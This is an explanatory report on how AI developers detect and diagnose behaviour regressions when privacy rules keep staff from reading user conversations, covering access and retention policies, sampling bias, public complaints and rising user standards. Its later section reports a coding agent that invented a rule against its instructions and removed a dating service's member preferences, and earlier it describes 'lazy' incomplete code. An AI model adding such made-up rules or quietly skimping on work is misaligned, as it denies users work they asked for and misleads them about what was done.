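# Detecting behaviour regressions in deployed AI models when staff may not freely read user conversations

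## Production regressions and staff access to conversations

Companies that run AI assistants frequently retrain the model, reword its instructions or move it to different hardware. Most of these changes go unnoticed outside the company, but users sometimes say that the model has got worse. The best evidence of whether they are right, and of what went wrong, is in their stored conversations, which the engineers who could find the fault are mostly not allowed to open. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that its privacy controls had kept engineers from conversations they needed to reproduce a series of faults in its Claude models.

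### What a production regression is

Engineers call the live system that customers use "production", and they call it a "regression" when a change breaks something that used to work. A production regression in an AI system is a worsening of the released system's behaviour caused by a change to the model or to anything around it. If more users go away unhappy in September than in August because they brought harder tasks, that is not a regression, since no change to the system caused it.

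A change at any of four layers can cause a regression. The deepest layer is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine which word the model is likely to write next. If a developer retrains a model on users' ratings and users like agreement, the new version may go along with mistakes that the old one corrected. The second layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. A new line asking for shorter answers might lead the model to skip steps in a calculation. The third is the harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. In a coding agent, which reads and edits a programmer's files, a harness that discards old messages too early leaves the agent with no record of a file it edited an hour before. The fourth is the serving stack, the hardware, compilers, routing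 and sampling code that turn model weights into responses. In August 2025, a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

Users can't see these four layers. A complaint such as "It ignores my instructions" could describe a fault at any of them, or a bad answer from a system that is working properly. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good reply and a bad one within a minute.

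Detection means establishing that behaviour has changed for the worse, and diagnosis means finding which change caused the regression and how. Counts can be enough for detection, without anyone reading conversations. If the share of coding sessions that end with a working program drops from one week to the next, and the users and their tasks have stayed much the same, something has probably broken. Diagnosis usually needs an actual input that triggers the fault, which an engineer can run repeatedly while swapping one component at a time. The natural source is a transcript, the stored text of a user's conversation with the model, including any tool calls. A developer that has detected a regression but cannot diagnose it can still undo its latest change without knowing whether that was the cause. This works tolerably if there was only one recent change, but badly if there were several.

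Developers also try to catch faults as they release a change. In a canary release, they give the change to a small share of traffic first and watch for faults before extending it. In an A/B test, they assign users at random to the old or new version and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change. Both methods detect only what the developer measures, and rare faults are easy to miss in a small group. If a service answers 100,000 requests a day and a canary takes 1% of them, a fault that spoils one response in a thousand will appear in the canary about once a day.

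After releasing a change, the developer has to work with signals that do not require staff to read conversations. One is the feedback rate, the share of responses or sessions that users rate, or rate badly. Another is classifier telemetry, which labels live conversations automatically and gives staff counts but no text. It is usually used to estimate the prevalence of a behaviour, the true share of conversations in which it occurs. In aggregate analysis, a machine groups and summarises many conversations, and staff see only group descriptions and totals. Aggregate analysis often includes two privacy protections. A minimum cluster size is the number of conversations or accounts below which the system withholds a group from analysts. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result, and systems usually achieve it by adding noise. All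 these signals matter more when staff may read less text, and companies differ a good deal in how much they allow.

### When staff may open a conversation

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each make models and sell assistants that run on them. Cursor is a code editor that sends its users' code to several companies' models. The information below about their rules for staff comes almost entirely from the companies themselves, and outsiders have few ways to check whether staff follow them. Many of the pages that set out these rules are undated, and the companies revise them often, so "as of" gives a date when the wording was as described.

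The surest way for a user to have staff read a conversation is to submit a feedback report, which gives them permission to read the attached transcript. As of 8 July 2026, Anthropic's rule for consumer conversations was that employees could not open them, with only two exceptions, one of which was this kind of consent. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, can send a report with a typed command. Google collects more with each report. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, dated 27 March 2026 with explanations last updated on 5 May, feedback includes the last 24 hours of chats and any files in them, even if the user has turned off the setting that saves activity, and specially trained teams review it. The extra context helps with diagnosis because a conversation can go wrong well before the reply that annoys the user.

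All three companies permit human review of conversations when they suspect misuse. Anthropic's second exception is for enforcing its Usage Policy, and it allows only designated members of the Trust & Safety team to read conversations, on a need-to-know basis. Google uses human reviewers for safety purposes regardless of the user's settings. This access does little to help with a regression, because the reviewers are looking for misuse by users, and the engineer looking for a server fault is usually a different person without the same access.

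The companies differ most sharply on troubleshooting. As of 2 December 2026, OpenAI allowed a limited number of authorised staff and contractors to read consumer content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or troubleshoot, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. The support item covers users who write in about their accounts, and also troubleshooting "issues affecting the product experience". The natural reading is that this troubleshooting needs no request from the user whose conversation is read. A production regression is surely such an issue, so an engineer at OpenAI has a written ground for asking to see affected conversations, subject to technical controls and a log of every access. Anthropic's list of exceptions for consumer accounts has no equivalent. Google falls between the two. It lists fixing bugs and troubleshooting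 failures among the interests that justify its processing of Gemini data under EU and UK law, but a legal basis for processing is less specific than a rule about which employees may read conversations.

Consent to training can give another group of staff access to conversations, and again they are not the people who maintain the servers. As of 17 August 2026, Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says that when users have allowed their chats to be used to improve Claude, a small number of staff involved in model training may have access to those chats after software has detached them from the user's identity. This is a third route to access, in addition to the two in the July rule. OpenAI assumes the equivalent permission unless the user opts out. Google gives the most detail about what its reviewers do. The reviewers, who include contractors, take a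 subset of chats, judge whether the responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones. This is the closest that any of these policies comes to describing a regular check on quality, although Google presents it as a way of improving models and doesn't mention comparing releases there.

Anthropic's training route is fairly new in its present form. On 28 August 2025 the company announced, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), that users of its Free, Pro and Max plans would choose whether their chats and coding sessions could be used for training. If they agreed, Anthropic would keep new or resumed conversations for five years instead of 30 days. Existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude after that date. Anthropic had originally planned for the policy to take effect on 28 September. The change did not apply to commercial services.

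Anthropic described these changes as giving users a choice. Writing for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to terms of service, Wheeler (2025) interpreted the same documents as a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Previously, Anthropic trained on such data only if a user had enabled it; now it could do so unless a user disabled it. The two accounts are compatible, but Wheeler's is more useful here because the default decides what happens to the conversations of people who click through without reading. The change very likely increased the number of conversations that someone at Anthropic may read, but it did not give the engineers who investigate a fault a right to read them.

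The remaining ground for access is a legal demand, which all three companies provide for. Legal demands have little bearing on regressions, except that a copy of a conversation is occasionally kept past its normal retention period.

### How long the text survives

Even staff with permission to read a conversation cannot do so once the text has been deleted. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, as of 10 July 2026, the company removes a consumer conversation from its back-end systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. If the user has allowed training, a de-identified copy may stay in the training pipelines for up to five years. Anthropic also keeps submitted reports for five years. If an automated safety system flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, so it may still have the scores after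 the text is deleted.

OpenAI removes deleted consumer chats within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them or must keep them for security or legal reasons. Google deletes saved Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but users can change that to 3 or 36 months, or turn automatic deletion off. If a user turns saving off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours. Google keeps chats that a human reviewer has seen for up to three years, disconnected from the account, even if the user deletes everything else.

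These retention periods matter because identifying a regression requires comparing behaviour before and after a change. Suppose a service deletes text 30 days after it is written, and a faulty change goes out on the first of the month. Complaints build slowly, and an investigation opens five weeks later. By then, every conversation from before the change is gone, along with those from the first few days after it, so even staff with full permission to read conversations could not make the comparison from the text. Any counts stored at the time would still be available.

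### Business, API and zero-retention customers

Businesses mostly use models through an API, a connection that lets their own software send requests, or through workplace versions of the chat products. They can keep much of their text out of the developer's reach. OpenAI stated in its enterprise privacy commitments of 8 January 2026 that it does not train on business or API data by default, and that customers of its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare products control how long it keeps their data. An undated guide from Usercentrics, a privacy-software vendor, gives a second-hand account of when staff may read conversations. According to the guide, authorised employees may open ChatGPT Enterprise conversations to resolve incidents, to recover a conversation with the user's explicit permission, or where the law requires it. For the Team product and the API, it lists grounds that include engineering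 support and abuse investigations. If the guide is right, "resolve incidents" could cover investigating a regression.

API providers tend to keep text for about a month. As of 23 November 2026, OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, as of 8 June 2026, gives the same figure for API inputs and outputs, with exceptions for policy enforcement, legal requirements, special agreements and services that store files at the customer's request. However, Anthropic's developer page *API and data retention*, as of 25 November 2026, lists conversation content as "not retained by default" except for certain models. The default may have changed between June and November, or one of the pages may be loosely worded. Google leaves the Gemini activity settings of work and school accounts to the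 customer's administrator.

The strictest arrangement is zero data retention, under which the provider does not store a customer's conversations after responding. There are exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, and the arrangement does not cover features that must store data to work, such as batch jobs. OpenAI retains images that its classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review. Outside such exceptions, no transcript exists for staff to request. Even then, Anthropic may keep usage statistics if a zero-retention customer leaves metrics logging on in Claude Code.

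This changed in 2026 for the most capable models. On 9 June, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for what it calls Covered Models, at first Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards. Anthropic said in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that the reason was misuse that shows only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Customers objected, and *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported on 2 September that the company was backing away. That headline overstates the change, because 30 days is still the default in Anthropic's *Covered Models* as of 24 November 2026. Eligible customers can have zero retention with the Fable models for a limited time, until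 Anthropic's monitoring data can be kept on infrastructure the customer controls.

OpenAI took the opposite position to Anthropic. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that examine related requests together and give OpenAI staff only the category and severity of an alert. Staff do not see the content, even when the system flags it, unless the customer chooses to share it. Axios contrasted the two companies' policies in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), published on 19 August, the day of OpenAI's announcement.

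The dispute over retention is separate from the question of who may read the conversations. Under the Covered Models policy, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations by default. Approved reviewers carry out any human review, and Anthropic gives flagged content as an example of what they might review. Anthropic may therefore hold thirty days of text that an engineer investigating a quality complaint cannot read. OpenAI's alerts concern misuse and agents that exceed their authority, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that slightly worse answers would trigger them.

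Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, as of 16 June 2026, describes a scheme in which enrolled business customers receive a log entry each time an Anthropic employee views their stored API content. The entry names the employee's department but not the individual. The only two reasons for access are a safety review and the investigation of an incident "affecting your organization". A regression might qualify under the second, but the definition leaves unclear whether a modest decline in quality counts as an incident.

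Cursor adds another company between the user and the model provider. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* states that, with Privacy Mode on, Cursor does not train on customer data and the model providers neither store it nor train on it, with an exception for prompts that trigger abuse detectors. As of 14 August 2026, Cursor's *Privacy and data* states that the mode is on by default for teams and that an administrator can stop members from turning it off. When the mode is off, code, prompts and editor actions may be used for training, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks policy changes. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026) dates the latest recorded revision to 3 September 2026. That revision added Meta to the providers whose retention policies users should review. When a Cursor user in Privacy Mode complains that the agent has become careless, the fault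 may lie in Cursor's harness or in another company's model, and that other company will normally have no transcript to review with Cursor.

| Service and policy dates | What opens text to people or to training | How long text lasts | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer (July–August 2026) | Submitted report; Usage Policy review; consent to training, for a few training staff | Up to 30 days after deletion; 5 years for reports and for training copies; 2 years if flagged | Incognito chats, for training |
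| Anthropic, API and business (June–November 2026) | Safety review; incident affecting the customer; submitted report | API: 30 days; workplace chats: until the customer deletes them | Nearly all text under zero retention |
| OpenAI, consumer (2 December 2026) | Abuse or security; support and troubleshooting; legal matters; model improvement unless opted out | Up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions | Temporary chats, for training |
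| OpenAI, API (23 November 2026) | Training only by opt-in; for staff access, engineering support, abuse and legal compliance, as Usercentrics reports (undated) | Abuse logs: up to 30 days | Nearly all text under zero retention |
| Google, Gemini Apps (March–May 2026) | Review of a subset for quality; safety; feedback with up to 24 hours of chats | 18 months by default; 72 hours with saving off; 3 years once reviewed | Chats with saving off, for quality review, unless the user sends feedback |
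| Cursor (August–September 2026) | Training, with Privacy Mode off | Not stored by model providers in Privacy Mode, save for abuse cases | Privacy Mode users, for training |

### Why the limits exist

People tell these systems things they would not want a stranger to read. Anthropic advises consumers to think before entering bank details, health records, passwords or confidential papers, presumably because some people do enter them. OpenAI's business customers handle financial records, health data, business plans and unpublished research. A transcript from a coding agent can contain much of a company's source code. No filter reliably separates sensitive conversations from harmless ones in advance, so a rule that protects the sensitive ones has to cover nearly all conversations.

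Data-protection law also restricts staff access to conversations, but not absolutely. European law requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data and gives people a right to object to some uses. Google claims a legitimate interest in fixing bugs. The law can therefore allow staff to read conversations for debugging if the company can justify it, and Anthropic's stricter consumer rule looks more like a choice about what to promise than a requirement of every regulator. Health data is more tightly restricted. American health-service providers that want to send patient information to Claude need a signed agreement with Anthropic and can use only a limited set of features.

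Contracts with business customers often limit staff access to conversations. A bank or hospital has made promises to its own clients and cannot give their data to a supplier whose staff may browse it. These customers have considerable influence. In the argument over Covered Models, Anthropic was offering some of them a way around the retention rule within three months of it taking effect.

The companies also have to guard against their own employees. A person with open access to millions of private conversations could look up a former partner, a journalist or a competitor. Anthropic records each access to the retained Covered Model data in a log that reviewers cannot alter or suppress, and OpenAI monitors and logs all access to user content. Under controls like these, a debugging engineer can still read a conversation for a good reason but has to justify each reading. That requirement alone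 rules out the casual skimming that often helps people notice when a system has started behaving strangely.

### The selection problem

Under these rules combined, a developer can still read a fair number of conversations. These are not a random sample of conversations on the service, and the reasons a conversation becomes readable are often related to the behaviour being studied.

A little arithmetic shows what follows. Let *p* be the prevalence of some bad behaviour. Let *a* be the chance that a conversation with the behaviour becomes readable, and *b* the chance for a conversation without it. The share of readable conversations that show the behaviour is then

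*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

This equals *p* only when *a* and *b* are the same. Suppose a service relies on submitted reports, and 1% of its million conversations show a behaviour. If users report 2% of the affected conversations and 0.1% of the rest, staff receive 200 reports that show the behaviour and 990 that do not. The behaviour then appears in about 17% of the conversations staff read, compared with 1% of all conversations.

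A rise in the reports would reliably indicate a rise in the behaviour only if this distortion stayed constant. If a new release doubles the prevalence to 2%, staff get 400 bad transcripts and 980 others, and the bad share rises to 29%. If the release changes nothing but a popular post about the fault makes affected users twice as likely to report it, staff get 400 bad transcripts and 990 others, and the share is again 29%. Staff could not tell from the reports alone whether the behaviour had become more common or affected users had become more likely to report it.

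The same 400 transcripts may be excellent for diagnosis, because an engineer trying to reproduce a fault needs only one good example, however it was chosen. Submitted reports are therefore much better for showing that a fault exists, and what it looks like, than for showing how common it is or whether it is becoming more common. But users are more likely to report faults they can see. They report a Thai word in the middle of an English sentence, but they may not report an answer that flatters them or a plausible error in a field they do not know, and may even give it a thumbs-up.

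Each of the other routes covers a skewed set of conversations. Safety flags select for suspected harm, so they will not catch a model that has become worse at arithmetic. Training consent selects for consumers who agreed or never changed the setting, and it leaves out the businesses whose long automated tasks may be the first to suffer from a fault in a harness. If Google draws its reviewed subset at random, the subset is close to an unbiased sample, but only of chats by people who leave saving switched on. Aggregate tools cover more conversations than human readers do, but they also leave some out, as Anthropic's tool Clio does.

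The standard correction for an uneven sample is to weight each observation by one over its chance of selection, so that a conversation from a group half as likely to appear counts double. This requires knowing those chances, and here they depend on how annoyed people were, which nobody has measured. The correction fails completely where the chance is zero. A zero-retention customer whose traffic is never flagged and who sends no feedback contributes no transcripts, and reweighting other people's conversations cannot show what happened in that customer's conversations.

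The rules on access also change. When Anthropic's new consumer terms took effect in October 2025, the set of users whose conversations training staff could read changed within weeks. If a behaviour had become more common in those conversations that autumn, the cause might have been a worse model or a different group of users.

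## Public complaints as a warning signal

Privacy rules stop most staff from opening user conversations, but users can publish their own. Someone who gets a bad answer can post a screenshot on X or Reddit within a minute, and an engineer can read it there. Under rules as strict as Anthropic's, a public post may be the first example of a fault that the people able to fix it are allowed to see.

### How posts reach a developer

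Programmers often complain on Hacker News and GitHub, while other users go to X or Reddit. Company staff read these sites and sometimes reply, and complaints they overlook can still reach them through the press. In April 2026 a senior director at AMD, who had analysed Claude Code logs, wrote on GitHub that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. According to Gaugr, a vendor's blog, four news outlets then covered the controversy.

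Public posts arrive quickly, and they can describe symptoms nobody at the company thought to look for. In late 2023 Digital Trends quoted a user of OpenAI's GPT-4 who complained that the model had refused to convert a file because the file was too long, and had written only the first three lines of a table. An engineer can turn a complaint that specific into a test in a few minutes by asking the model for a twenty-row table and counting the rows it returns. Some users also share a link to the whole chat. StationLM's summary of an OpenAI podcast says such links make debugging possible, and contrasts them with vague feedback.

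Most posts contain much less. A typical screenshot shows one question and one reply, usually without the system prompt, the settings, or the earlier messages that may have caused the problem. It rarely shows which version of the model wrote the reply, and the user cannot know which server ran it. The company may have all of this information, but posting a screenshot, unlike submitting a report, does not give its engineers permission to look at it.

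The number of complaints also doesn't show how common a problem is, since a hundred complaints could come from a thousand bad conversations or from a million. Researchers can measure complaints as a share of all posts on a forum, as *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) did for the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about a perceived recent drop in quality rose from 3.9% of the total in November 2023 to 5.0% late in the study, and posts expressing frustration or hatred about product updates rose from 2.4% to 7.8%. But people who are content with an answer seldom post about it, so even these percentages are a poor guide to the share of conversations that go wrong.

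Complaints of decline are also nearly constant across products. The AI Downside's *'Gotten Lazy'* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI, collected a week of them from Reddit in August 2026. Users said that the search assistant Perplexity had become lazy, that some providers had weakened the DeepSeek model and that Claude had become terse. Others objected to tighter usage limits on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or missed a Gemini model they preferred. Some of these complaints concerned a change in price or allowance, which is a real grievance but not a production regression.

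### The "lazy" GPT-4 of 2023

Even a large volume of complaints can settle little, as an early case shows. By late 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, users had been saying for months that GPT-4 was getting worse in ChatGPT. They complained especially of incomplete code, where the model would write part of a program and leave a comment with instructions for the user to fill in the rest.

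OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's X account on 8 December that it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier", that it had not updated the model since 11 November, and that the behaviour was not intentional. The reply puzzled users. One asked how a model could change if nobody had changed it, another wondered whether people's expectations were rising, and a third suggested that the model had learned from human writing to produce less work in winter.

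In a follow-up post, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, OpenAI said it did not think the model had changed itself. It added that differences in behaviour can be subtle, that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded", and that customers and employees may take a long time to notice. The November update itself could therefore have made some answers worse, and users could have needed a few weeks to see the pattern. The next day OpenAI said that it tests new models offline and in A/B tests before deciding whether they are an improvement. A model can pass such tests on average and still be worse at finishing long pieces of code.

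The best public evidence came from outside the company. The makers of aider, a programming assistant that can run on various models, built a test of 89 tasks in which the model had to move a block of code within a large file. They chose tasks that tend to provoke lazy comments and checked that the moved code was still roughly its original size. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports that the November version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% with aider's usual edit format and left lazy comments on 12 tasks. The June version scored 26%, even though 28% of the tasks were too long for it to read.

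So the symptom was real and an outsider could reproduce it. The difference of six percentage points between versions could easily be due to chance, because it amounts to only about five of the 89 tasks. When aider asked for edits in a different format, the November version rose to 61% and the June version to 59%, so the harness affected the result far more than the choice of model did.

In January 2024 OpenAI released another version of GPT-4 Turbo, "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'" (OpenAI, 2024, *New embedding models and API updates*). On aider's test it did better than November's version in the old format but worse in the new one, and aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* concluded that it seemed lazier overall. A user on Cursor's forum offered *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version* as confirmation of what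 people were already posting on Discord, X and Reddit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said soon afterwards that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). In April aider (2024) found the next release more prone to lazy coding than either preview.

OpenAI had acknowledged the behaviour and tried to reduce it, but had not said what caused it or how often it occurred. The aider tests used fixed model versions through the API, so they did not show that ordinary ChatGPT users got lazier answers in December than in October.

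### Rising standards for unchanged models

The user who asked about expectations raised the possibility that people who get used to better AI may grow dissatisfied with a model that has not changed. Complaints alone cannot test this, because it requires many people to judge the same unchanged models over a long period without knowing which models they are judging.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found such a record in Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two models, and votes for one, calls a tie, or says that both are bad. Only then does the site show the models' names. The study used 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs in which both models were fixed, meaning that each was either a dated version that a company promises not to alter or a model whose weights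 are public. The researchers excluded names such as "gemini-pro" that can point to a changing model. They accepted that products sometimes change, and cited earlier measurements in which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 behaved differently.

They describe a vote with a simple model. The voter perceives the two answers as having quality *q*₁ and *q*₂, and has a threshold *r* that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The vote is "both are bad" when

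max(*q*₁, *q*₂) < *r*.

Suppose a voter would score two answers 6 and 4 out of 10. If the voter's threshold for an acceptable answer is 5, the first answer wins. If the threshold rises to 7, the voter rejects both but still thinks the first is better. Rising standards should therefore increase "both are bad" votes but have little effect on which model wins the remaining votes, since voters can compare two answers on a screen without remembering a standard.

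To measure the change, the study fitted a line for each pair of models:

share of "both are bad" votes = *α* + *β* × months since May 2023.

Each pair has its own starting level *α*, so stronger models joining the site cannot distort the result. The slope *β*, common to all pairs, was estimated at 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs received at least fifty votes in both the early and the late part of the period. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

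The ranking held steady at least in 2024, the year with 92% of the votes. The stronger model's share of decisive votes that year had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a margin of error of about ±2 points across the 2024 data as a whole, while rejections rose by about 14 points. In 2023 the stronger model's share had dipped by as much as 9 points, but there were few votes and only a small set of early models.

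Chen and colleagues checked four possible reasons why voters rejected more answers: their questions had become harder, the companies were running the "fixed" models differently, Arena had changed its page, or the same people had become harsher.

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" votes, points a month |
|---|---|
| All pairs of unchanged models | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompt | 1.63 |
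| Easy English prompts with a single reply | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Within the periods between changes to Arena's page | 1.03 |
| Same voter, followed for at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair again, over a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

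The rise in harshness remained when the researchers compared each voter's earlier and later votes, so it was not simply a result of sceptics replacing early enthusiasts. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote, presumably because they had already used better AI elsewhere. Voters were no harsher when they had just seen a strong model in the previous comparison, so their standards seem to change slowly.

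The check on how companies ran the models is the weakest, because it relies on answer length, and a fault in a serving stack can make answers worse without making them shorter. But seventeen of the eighteen models that Chen and colleagues examined individually showed a significant rise. So many models from different developers are unlikely to have developed hidden faults at the same pace.

Other limits affect how far the result applies to a product. The data stop in August 2024, and standards may have risen faster or slower since. Arena identified voters by network address, so "the same voter" may be a household or an office. Its visitors came to compare models, whereas customers come to get work done and know which model is answering. The log contains no text, so the researchers could not check whether people were asking the same things. They also could not tell whether voters demanded more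 or noticed more flaws. Nobody measured how many of these rejections would have led to a public complaint.

### Correcting for the drift

Because the models drifted together, the researchers could estimate the drift on some and subtract it from others. For each of the eighteen models, they used only the pairs without that model to work out how much harsher voters were each month than at the start. They subtracted these amounts from the votes on the model's own pairs and measured the remaining trend. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still showed a significant rise, and one showed a significant fall.

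A developer could use the same method on its own ratings by keeping an old model in service as a reference. Suppose that over three months users' rejections of the current assistant rise by 6 points, and their rejections of the unchanged reference, judged blind on similar requests, rise by 5. A regression could then account for only 1 point of the increase. It could account for 5 points if rejections of the reference had risen by just 1. Chen and colleagues suggest that saved pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter reference, since an old model still has to answer new questions. They also advise reporting the uncorrected figure, because users' needs may have grown.

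Staff cannot apply this correction to public posts, because nobody posts blind judgments of an unchanged reference model. As a rough substitute, they can track complaints about several companies at once. If complaints about all of them rise over the same few months, a shared change in users' expectations is more likely than simultaneous regressions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the companies' products also keep changing.

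### Slow rises, sudden rises and new symptoms

One way to judge a complaint signal is to ask how much more probable it is with a regression than without one. Multiplying the prior odds of a regression by that ratio gives the new odds. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior odds are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. A slow rise in complaints is common either way, so its ratio might be 1.5, which raises the probability only to about 14%. If users instead start to report Thai characters in English answers, the ratio might be 50, which raises the probability to about 85%. This ratio is much higher because users' rising standards can explain a slow rise in complaints, but not reports of Thai characters.

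A sudden rise in complaints is ambiguous evidence that a model has changed. Standards on Arena drifted by 1.71 points a month, so a jump of 5 points in a week would equal about three months of ordinary drift. But in the study, rejections of models that had not changed rose by 5.0 points around the arrival of GPT-4o in May 2024, and by 8.7 points in August 2024, when traffic to the site surged. Rejections fell slightly around the arrival of a different top model that April. A developer that sees complaints jump should therefore check what it released that week, and also whether a competitor has just launched something or many new users have arrived.

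A slow rise in complaints is weak evidence of a regression, but it doesn't show that the system is healthy. Anthropic said the early reports about Claude in August 2025 were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The reports became more frequent and persistent by the end of the month, with a spike on 29 August, and the faults proved to be real.

The same thing happened more gradually in 2026. In its account of 23 April, Anthropic described three separate changes to Claude Code. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it told the model to write less between steps. Someone who never left a session idle would not have met the second fault, so two customers could truthfully give opposite reports on the same day. According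 to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. Together, the reports looked like a vague general decline, which is also how complaints would look if users' standards had risen. Anthropic's staff began investigating in early March, but at first they could not reproduce the problem in their own use of the product or in their tests. The Decoder reported that a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in quality from the third change.

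Staff can learn more from these posts by sorting them by date, product and feature than by counting the total. The three faults affected Claude Code but not the API, so many complaints from users of the coding agent and relatively few from businesses using the same models through the API would have pointed to the harness as the source. Staff can make this comparison without reading private text, but it depends on posters saying what they were using.

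### Complaints that spread

Counting posts also goes wrong when one post causes the next. In late November 2026 several developers claimed that Claude was secretly sabotaging their work on AI models. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) recounts that an artist who posts as Astropulse was sceptical until he read these claims and examined his own project. He found that an image model Claude had helped to build still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with a Gemini model produced clean ones after 4,000. The next morning Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper, said that he had asked the Gemini model to look for "subtle sabotage" in his company's code and that it had reported some.

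These observations are not independent, because each person went looking because of someone else's post, and Kozloski told the checking model what to find. Asking the model that users complained about is no more reliable. The software founder Drew Breunig, cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* ("Claude invents its own rules"), pointed out that a model will nearly always apologise after a failed session, even if its decision was right.

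Kozloski did have firmer evidence, a timeline he published from work logs and code history. By his account, Claude agreed to keep members' preferences about looks, but its helper agents then labelled skin tone a protected trait, and the preferences disappeared from the code. Keeper says that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything and attributed some of the behaviour to excessive caution, in which the model keeps following rules it made up during a long task. The two sides disagree much more about the cause than about the symptom, and an engineer needs to know the symptom first. An agent that invents a rule against its instructions has a fault, but to establish a regression, someone would have to show that earlier versions did this less.

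Public complaints can prompt more complaints, so a developer can give more weight to reports that predate the first widely shared post, or that describe the same odd detail in different words. It can also count accounts instead of posts. Organised campaigns by rivals or angry customers call for the same checks, and copied wording is an obvious sign of one. But the spread of complaints can also help uncover a real fault, because a user who had blamed a clumsy prompt for a bad answer may read someone else's post, look again and recognise the same problem.

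### Faults that companies were slow to admit

In April 2026, Claude Code users objected to how Anthropic had responded to their complaints. Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) appeared in Fortune nine days before Anthropic's account of the three changes. Her second article, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026), reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company then said it had made some changes for users' benefit, to reduce delays and the use of tokens, the units of text that count towards a user's limits. Several customers said they felt "gaslit", and one complained that he had been made to question the quality of his own work. The independent developer Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems".

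Anthropic rejected accusations that it lacked openness, citing its detailed technical account and a public list of changes. Many users suspected that it was degrading its models to save scarce computing power, but Anthropic says it does not deliberately degrade them. The published account explains the three faults well enough without that motive, but the company wrote it, and outsiders cannot check why it decided to reduce reasoning.

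Some critics supported their complaints with measurements. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The security company Veracode, however, found almost no difference between Claude versions, with the newest introducing a vulnerability in 52% of test tasks and an older one in 51%. The two results may be compatible, because Veracode's tests would have missed a fault in Claude Code's harness if they ran the models without it.

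The study of rising standards gives companies a respectable reason to doubt their users, but a company could easily misuse it. The study describes an average drift over many months and cannot show that any particular complaint is mistaken. It is also not enough for a developer to say that the model has not changed, as OpenAI did in December 2023. Claude's weights had not changed in any of the three Claude Code faults, yet users were right that the product had become worse.

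## Feedback rates, A/B tests and usage metrics

Few users complain in public, but nearly all of them do things a developer can count, such as pressing rating buttons, asking the same question again, giving up halfway or coming back the next day. The product can log these events with the date, model version and server, and staff can study the totals without opening a conversation. Totals over millions of responses are much better evidence than a forum thread when a fault annoys many users. They are much less useful when a fault affects few users, and they can mislead when users enjoy the fault.

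### What developers count

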